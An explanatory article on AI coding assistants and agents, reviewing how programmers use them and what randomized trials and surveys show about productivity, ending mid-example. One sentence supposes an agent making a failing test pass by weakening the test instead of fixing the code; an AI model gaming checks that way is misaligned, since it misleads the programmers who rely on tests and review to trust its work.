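# AI coding assistants: their effect on programmers' productivity and on how programming skills are learned

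## How programmers work with AI assistants

An AI coding assistant is a tool that suggests, explains, writes or edits computer code. It is built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and source code to predict what comes next. GitHub Copilot, the first such tool in wide use, appeared in June 2022 and mostly suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Current tools can take a written description of a bug, find the files involved, edit them, run the tests and propose a finished fix. Employers mostly want to know whether programmers who use these tools produce more working software. Teachers and many programmers worry about what happens to people's own skills when the tool does work that used to give them practice. Both effects depend on which parts of the job the tool takes over.

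### From a reported problem to a release

Suppose a user of a travel app cannot enter 29 February as a date of birth. Someone describes the fault in the project's issue tracker, a shared list of problems and requests, usually on a platform such as GitHub. The team discusses what the form should do, including whether it should also refuse future dates, and assigns the issue to a programmer. The programmer opens a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect colleagues' code, then finds the function that checks dates and corrects it. Normally they also add a test, a few lines of code that call the function with 29 February 2000 and 29 February 2001 and check that it accepts the first and rejects the second.

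Once the change works, the programmer records it as a commit, a saved and described set of changes that anyone can later reverse. One or more commits go into a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the project. A colleague reviews it and might notice that a second form in the app has the same fault, or might ask for more idiomatic code, meaning code written the way experienced users of the language usually write it. After any revisions, someone merges the branch into the main version. The traveller gets the corrected form only with the next release, a packaged version of the app with a version number and a list of changes.

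An agent can now do the middle of this sequence, from creating the branch to opening the pull request. People still decide what the software should do, review and merge the pull request, and decide when to release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, gives none of the current tools a role in the last two stages, combining pull requests into a project and releasing it.

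### Four generations of tools

Autocomplete was the first form of AI coding assistance. The tool suggests a line or a whole function at the cursor, based on the code written so far or a plain-language comment such as "true if this date exists". The programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. They have little to check at a time, and they check it while still thinking about that part of the code.

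Chat assistants followed with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The programmer asks a question, often pasting in some code or an error message, and gets back an explanation, a piece of code or both. Early chat assistants had access only to what the programmer pasted in, so the programmer had to move the code into the project and check whether it fit. In September 2023 Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with AI features, brought chat into the editor and gave it direct access to the code base. Demirer and colleagues leave chat out of their comparison because people use it on many platforms and for much besides programming. The omission is unfortunate for the study of learning, because chat makes it easiest for programmers to ask a question without also receiving a finished change.

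In early 2025, the tools began to edit and run code themselves. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these systems, defines a coding agent as a language model that writes code in a loop with other tools that compile, run or test it. With a synchronous agent, the programmer describes a task and stays to watch. The agent searches the code base, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, while the programmer approves or stops its steps. Some of these agents run in the editor, and others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, also run from a command line. The resulting edits usually pass the tests the agent ran, but the programmer has to check that they do what the task required and that the tests were adequate. In the date example, an agent could make the failing test pass by correcting the function or by weakening the test, and the programmer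 can tell which it did only by looking at the changes.

An asynchronous agent works alone until it has finished. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague, and the agent edits the code on a cloud machine, runs tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. By October, developers could also call on it in a comment on an existing pull request. The agent then opens a second pull request on top of the first, and the original stays unchanged until a person merges the new one (GitHub, 2025). GitHub has since had the agent run an automated review of its work and revise it before requesting a human review. The programmer writes perhaps a paragraph and receives a pull request to check, without seeing the steps that led to it.

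The two kinds of agent overlap in practice. Codex and Claude Code can work either way, and a programmer may supervise one closely for a small repair and leave it alone for a larger job. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that operate independently for minutes or hours, whereas exchanges with chatbots are typically short and self-contained.

Programmers vary widely in how thoroughly they check agents' work. Amplifying, a little-known publisher that tracks agents' activity on public GitHub, examined 268 merged pull requests by agents in the summer of 2026, all from repositories that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). It found no human reviewer in 54.5% of them. The sample is small, and the figure probably overstates how much code is merged unread, because a programmer who reads a change and merges it without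 filing a formal review may well count as no reviewer. By contrast, the developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, do not accept code from agents at all, according to the project notice that Willison quotes. They will look at a concise outside pull request as a proof of concept, then write the change again themselves.

### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents have now completed some very hard jobs. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for its newest models, that the models helped its engineers with software migrations (moving a program to a new language or platform) that would otherwise have been infeasible. The models also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (turned it into code that a computer can check) in 30 hours. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, its researchers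 can give an agent a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced colleague several days, and direct the agent as it works. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Success rates are more useful than feats to a programmer deciding what to delegate. OpenAI has published rates for the tasks its researchers delegate to agents. In October 2026, agents finished without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The other 54% failed or needed help. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, the mix of tasks changed over the period, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone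 on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks earlier in the year took at least one human intervention.

Success also depends on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a model after training.

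These rates look modest beside a widely shared measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people take. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR marked any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

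Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such horizons with the companies' own records. He estimated that, at 80% reliability, an extrapolation of METR's chart put the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times the horizon he derived from OpenAI's internal work, which would make the latter about twelve minutes. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because the 26.7 hours was converted from a different index of AI ability and not measured by METR. But METR's own description of its tasks would lead one to expect a large gap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and that the human times are those of a capable newcomer, not of someone who already knows the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks.

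METR has since added more open-ended work. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Fixing a fault like the one with 29 February is close to the ideal task for an agent, because a test can settle whether the repair works. There is no such test for deciding whether a travel app should ask for a date of birth at all.

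Some programmers have already reorganized their day around these strengths. In October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average, and the agents' combined running time was 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. This is probably far from typical, because OpenAI doesn't limit its staff's use. The Rundown AI notes that running time is also a poor measure of the quality of the agents' work.

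### Delegation and tutoring use

Programmers can delegate a task to an AI assistant, so that it produces the solution and they do little of the reasoning. They can also use the same assistant as a tutor, doing the programming themselves and asking it for explanations, hints or criticism.

Two students might each need a function that returns the median of a list, the middle value once the numbers are in order. One delegates the task by typing "write this function" and pasting in the assignment. The assistant returns working code that sorts the list and includes a rule for lists of even length. The student hands it in and may never notice that either step required thought. The other student writes a version first, sees it return 9 for the list 3, 9, 4, and asks the assistant to "explain why my function is wrong". The assistant replies that the function takes the middle item without sorting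 the list. The student adds the sort, tries a list of four numbers, and discovers the problem with even-length lists on their own.

The wording of a request does not determine whether a programmer is delegating work to an assistant or using it as a tutor. A student may ask a chat assistant for an explanation and get corrected code along with it, and a student who simply pastes in that code has delegated the work. Someone else might have an agent write a function and then question it about each line until every choice makes sense, which falls somewhere in between. Autocomplete offers a solution before the programmer has asked for one, and an asynchronous agent returns a finished change, so using either as a tutor takes some deliberate effort. Delegation can still be sensible, since a programmer who has already written a function to compute a median twenty times would learn little by writing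 it again.

### How researchers measure the effects

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which programmers may use the assistant or, in some designs, which tasks they may use it on. Apart from the tool, the two groups differ only by chance, so a difference in results too large to be explained by chance suggests that the tool had an effect.

Employers have often already given an assistant to some teams and not to others. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in the two groups. If teams with the assistant go from 20 merged pull requests a month to 30, while teams without it go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 6 pull requests a month (10 minus 4). The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the assistant.

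A matched event study aligns programmers by the date each first used the tool, pairs each with a similar programmer who had not adopted it, and follows both before and after that date. The main risk is that people may adopt a tool just as a busy project begins, so the extra work from the project can be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the estimate from a trial is that an assistant saves 20% of the time on a task, with an interval from 5% lost to 45% saved, the data are still compatible with a small slowdown.

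Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If one group averages 65 points on a quiz and the other 60, and the standard deviation is 10, then d = (65 − 60) / 10 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the higher group then score above the lower group's average.

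## How much an assistant changes the time a task takes

An AI coding assistant saves time only if writing the request, waiting for the answer, checking it and fixing any errors together take less time than doing the work by hand. Three randomized studies have dominated the debate over how often that happens, and their results conflict. Freelancers with GitHub Copilot finished a small web server in less than half the time, company developers with Copilot completed about a quarter more pull requests, and experienced maintainers of open-source projects took 19% longer when they could use AI.

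### When the sum comes out ahead

Suppose the programmer of the travel app has to import a ferry company's timetables from a file format the programmer has never seen. By hand this would take 90 minutes, most of it spent reading the format's documentation. With an assistant, the programmer spends 5 minutes writing the request, 3 waiting, 15 comparing the result with the printed timetable and 12 fixing how the code handles sailings after midnight. The total is 35 minutes, which is 55 minutes less than by hand.

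The same programmer then turns to the fault with 29 February, which is in a function they wrote. They could correct it and add a test in 10 minutes. Describing the fault to the assistant takes 4 minutes, waiting takes 2, and reading the changes takes 6, because the assistant has also rewritten a neighbouring function. Restoring that function takes another 5, so the job takes 17 minutes instead of 10. These times are invented, but they illustrate why the same tool can help and hinder the same person in one afternoon. Knowing the code saves a programmer much more time when doing the work by hand than when explaining it to an assistant and checking the answer.

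Assistants also fail outright at times, and the programmer then does the work by hand after all. Let *h* be the time by hand, *a* the time one attempt takes (request, waiting and checking), *r* the repair time for a usable answer, and *p* the chance that the answer is usable. The expected time with the assistant is *a* + *pr* + (1 − *p*)*h*, which is less than *h* when

*a* < *p*(*h* − *r*).

If a task takes an hour by hand and a usable answer from an assistant takes 15 minutes to repair, an assistant with an 80% chance of giving a usable answer saves time on average when an attempt takes less than 36 minutes. With a 40% chance, the limit is 18 minutes.

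In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers who used assistants in October 2024 and again in April 2025, with 95 people answering both times. Of the respondents, 82% reported spending less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the saved time goes to "supervisory engineering work", their term for directing the assistant, evaluating its output and correcting it. However, respondents were judging their own time from memory, and only an experiment can show whether assistants save time overall.

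### A small web server

The best-known figure in this field comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers from Microsoft Research, MIT and GitHub, which makes Copilot. In May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release, they hired 95 programmers through the freelancing platform Upwork. Most were between 25 and 34 and lived in India or Pakistan, and they averaged six years of coding experience. The researchers gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot and a one-minute video on how to use it. The other 50 could use anything else, including web search.

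Every participant had to write a simple HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server answers a browser's requests for web pages. This one didn't have to handle network traffic. It took a request as text and returned a response as text, with the right error code if the file was missing or the request was malformed. Participants started from a skeleton project with twelve automatic tests, which they could read but not change. They were timed until they submitted code that passed all twelve. They also earned more for finishing sooner, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

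Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). People usually quote this as "55.8% faster", but a 55.8% reduction in time means working more than twice as fast. The share of people who finished was about 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, a difference that chance could easily explain.

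The comparison of times covers only 35 people in each group, because the rest did not complete both the task and the survey. Losing them removes some of randomization's protection against differences between the groups. It probably doesn't exaggerate Copilot's benefit, though, since more people dropped out of the group without Copilot, and slow programmers are the most likely to give up. The four slowest finishers, who each took over 300 minutes, were also in the group without Copilot, but the result held when Peng and colleagues left them out.

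The task limits how widely the result applies more than the sample does. The twelve tests let programmers check their code in almost no time, the new code did not have to fit any existing code, and nobody reviewed the programs for quality. In the inequality above, *a* and *r* were therefore about as small as they can be in professional work.

Later experiments with more demanding tasks mostly found smaller savings. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) report a randomized trial at Google in which developers were about 21% faster with AI on a task meant to resemble the company's own work. Borg (2025) reports a median reduction of 30.7% in task time in an experiment from late 2024. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, notes that every extension of the Copilot experiment to a broader population has found a smaller saving than the original.

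### Copilot in ordinary company work

A laboratory task takes a programmer an hour or two, whereas a job also includes meetings, reviews and waiting for other people. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026) studied Copilot at work, using trials that Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had run to decide whether to buy it. The trials covered 4,867 developers in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was still an autocomplete tool.

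At Microsoft and Accenture, developers were chosen at random to have access to Copilot during the trial. A manufacturer gave everyone access within about six weeks but chose at random which teams went first. Output was measured by the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. Many developers with access never used Copilot. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up, and the company had to send two reminders.

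Low uptake shrinks the difference between the groups, so Cui and colleagues divide it by the extra share of developers who adopted the tool because of the offer. If an offer of Copilot raises output by 4% and leads an extra 20% of developers to adopt it, the implied effect on those adopters is 4% / 0.2 = 20%. The method is sound when the offer affects output only through use of the tool, but it magnifies chance differences along with real ones. According to their online appendix, developers offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests than those not offered it during the first 29 weeks of the Microsoft experiment. That scales up to 22%, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

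To make the estimate more precise, the main analysis also uses later weeks and gives more weight to those in which the two groups differed most in adoption. In this analysis, using Copilot increased pull requests by an estimated 26.1%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate. The company estimates below come from the June 2025 version of the paper by Cui and colleagues, which has the same combined result. Their intervals are calculated from the standard errors in that version.

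| Company | Developers analysed | Change in weekly pull requests | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | +54.0% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26.1% | +6% to +46% |

The combined figure weights each company's estimate by its precision, so Microsoft gets about 64% of the weight and the manufacturer only 6%, although the manufacturer had well over half of the developers. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. The incomplete data from that trial suggest a fall in output, with a very large margin of error. Including them lowers the combined estimate to 21.3%.

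Cui and colleagues also report a difference-in-differences estimate, which counts every adoption of Copilot, whether or not the random offer prompted it. That estimate is 6.2%, with a much smaller standard error of 1.7 points. The randomized estimate is more reliable, because people's choice of when to adopt a tool can bias the other one, but its confidence interval barely includes 6.2%. The trials therefore support a gain across the companies as a group, but its size is very uncertain.

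The gap between a 26% rise in output and Peng's 55.8% time saving is also wider than it looks. If working hours and the size of pull requests stay the same, completing 26% more pull requests means spending about 21% less time on each (1 − 1/1.26). The time saved on coding itself could be larger, since coding is only part of the job, or smaller, if developers split the same work into more pull requests.

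A later study at Microsoft, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), compared 16,223 engineers with themselves across 43 weeks. It also estimated a gain, with engineers completing 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it, for the same coding time. But the study did not randomize Copilot use, so engineers may have used it most in weeks when the work suited it. The study's checks for easier tasks can reduce this concern but not remove it.

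### Maintainers in their own repositories

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured how long real work took. Their organization, METR, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

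Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, preferably split into tasks of two hours or less, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each of the 246 tasks was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and logged their working time, including revisions after a colleague's review. Because the tasks were defined before the random assignment, developers could not appear more productive by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

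The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks that fell to the AI group were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts (116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others). Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with the equation

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F*,

where *T* is the time the task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the forecast time without AI. The slowdown is e^β − 1, the proportional difference between tasks with the same forecast. The developers themselves believed afterwards that AI had saved them time.

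METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity, and used 74 recordings that were complete enough and matched the logged times. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting the assistant, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They also spent slightly more time with nothing happening on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took about 9% of working time and waiting about 4%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is roughly 11 and 5 minutes. Together, these don't quite account for the extra 19 minutes, so some of the loss must have come from elsewhere, such as prompting.

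### Why the maintainers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine. They call these results suggestive, and the analyses split an already small study into smaller groups.

Unreliable output is the most direct of the five factors. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions that Cursor generated. All of them said they modified the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reversed all the changes and solved it by hand. If an assistant succeeds at 44% of the tasks that would take an hour by hand, and each success needs 15 minutes of repair, it saves time on average only when prompting, waiting and checking take less than 20 minutes per task. This is a rough guide,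 because a single suggestion is often much smaller than a whole task.

AI was less likely to give good answers because the projects were large and some of what the developers knew about them was not written down. One developer explained that a particular odd line had to stay for compatibility with older versions, but the model had no access to that information. The developers also needed little help with familiar work. They had rated their experience with each type of task before the draw, and AI slowed them more on the types they knew well. AI could save a lot of time on unfamiliar tasks. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time estimated that the task would have taken three hours longer without AI.

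The fifth cause is the developers' excessive optimism about AI. They were free to stop using it on any task, so a tool that merely failed to help should have wasted little of their time. But they had no reason to stop if they thought it was saving them time.

The evidence counts against several explanations for the slowdown. An unfamiliar editor is unlikely to be the reason, because developers who used much the same editor with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI. Measuring time from the screen recordings gave nearly the same result as the developers' own logs, and most developers used models that were among the best available in early 2025. It is still unclear whether practice with the tool matters. The slowdown hardly changed over the first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, but one person is too few to show that practice was the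 reason.

One of the nine unclear factors is whether AI led developers to do more than the task required. When AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast time, but the difference could be due to chance, and the code may only have been wordier. Some developers found work with AI less tiring, which would be a reason to accept a slower pace. After the study, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor.

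One participant's experience shows how these delays add up. The sole active maintainer of a project that imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript completed nine tasks with AI allowed and ten without. Some of the AI tasks involved writing large numbers of similar tests, which should suit an assistant. The agent had plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, but it kept failing to follow the project's conventions, adding needless comments and testing things that nobody had reported. The maintainer refined the request until the agent produced three or four good tests in a row. The agent would then start making mistakes again, and the maintainer had to start a new session with the same request. One batch of tests took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the forecast one hour.

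Forecasts for work without AI were also wrong, some too high and some too low, so that overrun can't be attributed to the agent alone. The maintainer found the repetitive work more engaging with an agent but did not think it went faster. Many of the departures from convention would not have mattered in a new or disposable project.

### What can reconcile the three results

The kind of task explains much of the difference between the freelancers' results and the maintainers'. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic HTTP server probably resembles much of the code the models trained on, and the participants could see the tests it had to pass. The maintainers were working inside a large program with its own conventions, and their code had to satisfy a reviewer as well as the tests. Company work includes both kinds of task, so the average effect there should fall in between. Even among the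 maintainers, AI caused no slowdown on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. They could apparently tell where AI would help more, even though they were wrong about its average effect.

Assistants also seem to help less experienced programmers more, but the evidence is weak for a claim repeated so often. Peng and colleagues found larger savings among less experienced programmers, with a p-value of 0.063, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 6% of the time. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 39% among developers with shorter tenure and 13% among those with longer tenure, and by 40% among junior staff and 7% among senior staff. Neither difference is statistically significant. Newer employees were also more likely to adopt Copilot and keep using it, so an employer who simply offers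 the tool may see a larger gap between the groups than the tool itself causes.

Length of service is also a poor measure of programming experience. A programmer with twenty years' experience who has just joined Microsoft counts as a recent hire. The larger gains among recent hires may therefore come from their unfamiliarity with the company's code. The maintainers in METR's trial were both skilled and familiar with their code, so that trial can't separate the effects of skill and familiarity either. A trial could separate them by giving experienced programmers tasks in their own project and in a comparable one they had never seen, with and without AI in each.

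Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. The maintainers lost time even with much stronger models than the Copilot of 2022. Their familiarity with the code explains why they gained less than others, but to lose time, they must also have kept using the tool when it didn't help. The confidence interval includes slowdowns as small as 2%, so the true effect in that group may have been small.

It is also unclear whether skill with the assistant affects how much time it saves. Borg estimates a time saving of 55.9% for habitual users of AI, well above the median for the whole experiment, whereas Becker and colleagues found no meaningful difference by previous experience with such tools. Habitual users may have learned to use the tools better, or people whose work suits AI may be more likely to become habitual users.

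### The first trials of agents

All three studies tested tools that are now outdated. Peng and Cui studied autocomplete, and the models in METR's trial were several generations behind those of late 2026. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) stated in May that every productivity study in its field had tested code completion or conversational tools. METR's trial is a partial exception, since the maintainers used Cursor's agent features on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed, but these were early synchronous agents that the developers supervised closely. METR (2026) now considers it likely that AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its new data very weak evidence of how much.

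If a programmer can do something else while an asynchronous agent works, the wait does not use up the programmer's working time, even if the agent takes half an hour over a change. The programmer may take longer to check the code because they did not watch it being written, but they should have less to repair because the agent has tested it. Whether the programmer spends less time in total depends on how often the finished change is right.

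A small experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, the company behind the agent OpenHands, compared agents with the older kind of assistant. The newsletter RDEL's summary, *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, reports that 20 experienced Copilot users tried realistic tasks with each tool in random order. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. Those who succeeded also needed roughly half as much of their own time with OpenHands as with Copilot. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't compare either tool with programming by hand.

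*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that agents raised the accuracy of people's first solutions but not of their later extensions to the code. If that pattern is common, a trial that measures time only until the first version works will overstate the time saved over the life of a program.

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), a registration by researchers at Stanford University, describes a far larger trial, which took place in August 2026 with 6,806 employees of an IT services company based in India. The researchers randomly assigned 849 employees to no AI, 2,977 to Copilot with only Claude Haiku (the smallest of three Claude models) and 2,980 to Copilot with the larger Sonnet and Opus as well. Participants had two sessions of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks in an application whose code had never appeared online. They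 could submit code as often as they liked, and saw how many tests it passed but not the tests themselves. The requirements came from a precise specification in one session and from an interview with someone who didn't program in the other. The registration gives the design but no results.

The trial measures how much people complete in a fixed time, so it will not produce a percentage directly comparable with METR's. It may reveal more about the effect of experience than the earlier studies could, because the researchers tested everyone's coding knowledge beforehand and recorded their years of work. They predict that AI will give more help to people with more knowledge and experience, the reverse of the pattern in the Copilot studies. Their choice of tasks may favour that outcome, because they removed every task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt when given the written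 assignment. This excludes much of the work where a beginner with an agent would gain most.

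## Why measurements of the speed-up disagree

Studies disagree partly because they look at different tasks and programmers, and partly because of how researchers measure the speed-up. Programmers are poor judges of how much time an assistant saves them. Many now refuse to do certain tasks without an assistant, so researchers can't observe how long those tasks take unaided. Researchers also count different things, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same week of work.

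### What programmers believe

The maintainers in METR's early-2025 trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. When Becker and colleagues asked them after the study for an overall estimate, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) puts the gap between the forecast and the measured result at 43 percentage points.

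Outside experts made less accurate predictions. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. Becker and colleagues had told both groups about the study's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI.

Developers can misjudge AI's effect on their speed even after finishing the work, because they do each task only once, with AI or without, and never see how long it would have taken the other way. They have to estimate from a general impression, and someone who finds the work less tiring with AI could easily mistake that for speed.

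Surveys also rely on people's impressions of how much faster they work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, a time saving of 67% (1 − 1/3). That is more than the freelancers saved when building their small web server.

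METR also asked about the value of the work to respondents, their teams or their managers, and worded the question in three ways. One version asked how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value produced without AI, depending on the wording. METR used one wording to ask about three dates, and respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

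METR warns against taking these figures at face value. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects this is because they knew about the maintainers' mistake and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the published work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. A third did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and people with strong views on AI may have been the most likely to reply.

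The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This suggests people believe their answers, but METR considers it weak evidence of the tools' value. METR had Claude estimate the salaries, and employers get most of the benefit of faster work.

There is no reliable way to correct self-reported speed-ups. If the respondents were wrong by the same proportion as the maintainers, who took 119 minutes when they thought they had taken 80, a reported speed-up of 3 times would really be about 2 times, and a reported 1.4 times would be a slight slowdown. But the tools have improved since then, and the respondents do different work from the maintainers. METR knows of no study other than its own first trial that has both measured a speed-up and asked the same people to estimate it.

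### Missing tasks and missing developers

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, and a random draw again decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

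Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish a saving in either group. Posts soon presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost, a misreading that *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects. METR thinks the figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing share declined to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

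This is selection bias, the error that arises when the cases in a study differ systematically from the cases it should represent. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40. The true average saving is

(60 × 10% + 40 × 60%) / 100 = 30%.

If the developer withholds half of the tasks with large savings, 80 tasks enter the trial, and the average saving on those is

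(60 × 10% + 20 × 60%) / 80 = 22.5%.

Random assignment doesn't correct for the tasks developers withhold, because it only ensures a fair comparison among the tasks they submit. A larger trial wouldn't correct for this either if developers kept withholding the same kind of task. It would only make the 22.5% estimate more precise.

Better tools can make the problem worse. If a new model raises the large savings from 60% to 80%, and the developer now withholds 30 of those 40 tasks, the true average rises to 38% but the average in the trial falls to 20%. A researcher who ran both trials would conclude that the assistant had become less useful. METR expects the distortion to grow as the tools improve.

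Other tasks were randomly assigned but never finished. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon long tasks when AI is forbidden but complete them when it is allowed, the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer alike, and working without AI looks faster than it is. For this reason, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) rates missing outcomes as a separate source of bias in the trials it covers. METR judged the unfinished tasks a smaller problem than the withheld ones.

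METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes that higher expectations of AI did more to keep developers away, but the lower pay probably contributed. Only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and those who depended most on AI may have been the least willing to return. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the tools improved.

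In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to explore how much the missing work might matter. TFD estimates that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. If half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the ones that gained most, TFD estimates that the overall saving would be about 20%.

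TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect and doesn't offer the 20% as a best guess. The true figure could still be higher, because the tasks missing from the data could have gained more than any that remain. For example, if AI cut a job from 20 hours to 2, it would save 90% of the time.

Even without selection, repeated trials might give very different results. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the first trial, assuming that AI's effect varies between populations as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. If so, a repeat could plausibly find that developers take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, and the chance that AI slows developers down on average is between 66% and 79%. These numbers are rough because the assumed variation comes from other fields, but they suggest that results from 16 maintainers of large projects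 are a poor guide to AI's effect on other groups of programmers.

### What researchers count

In both of METR's trials, developers recorded how long they spent on each task. This becomes difficult when they run agents on several tasks at once, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also notes. Suppose a programmer has three tasks that would each take an hour by hand. With an agent, each takes 5 minutes to describe and 10 minutes to check, and the agent works alone for 45 minutes in between. The programmer starts three agents one after another and checks each result in turn.

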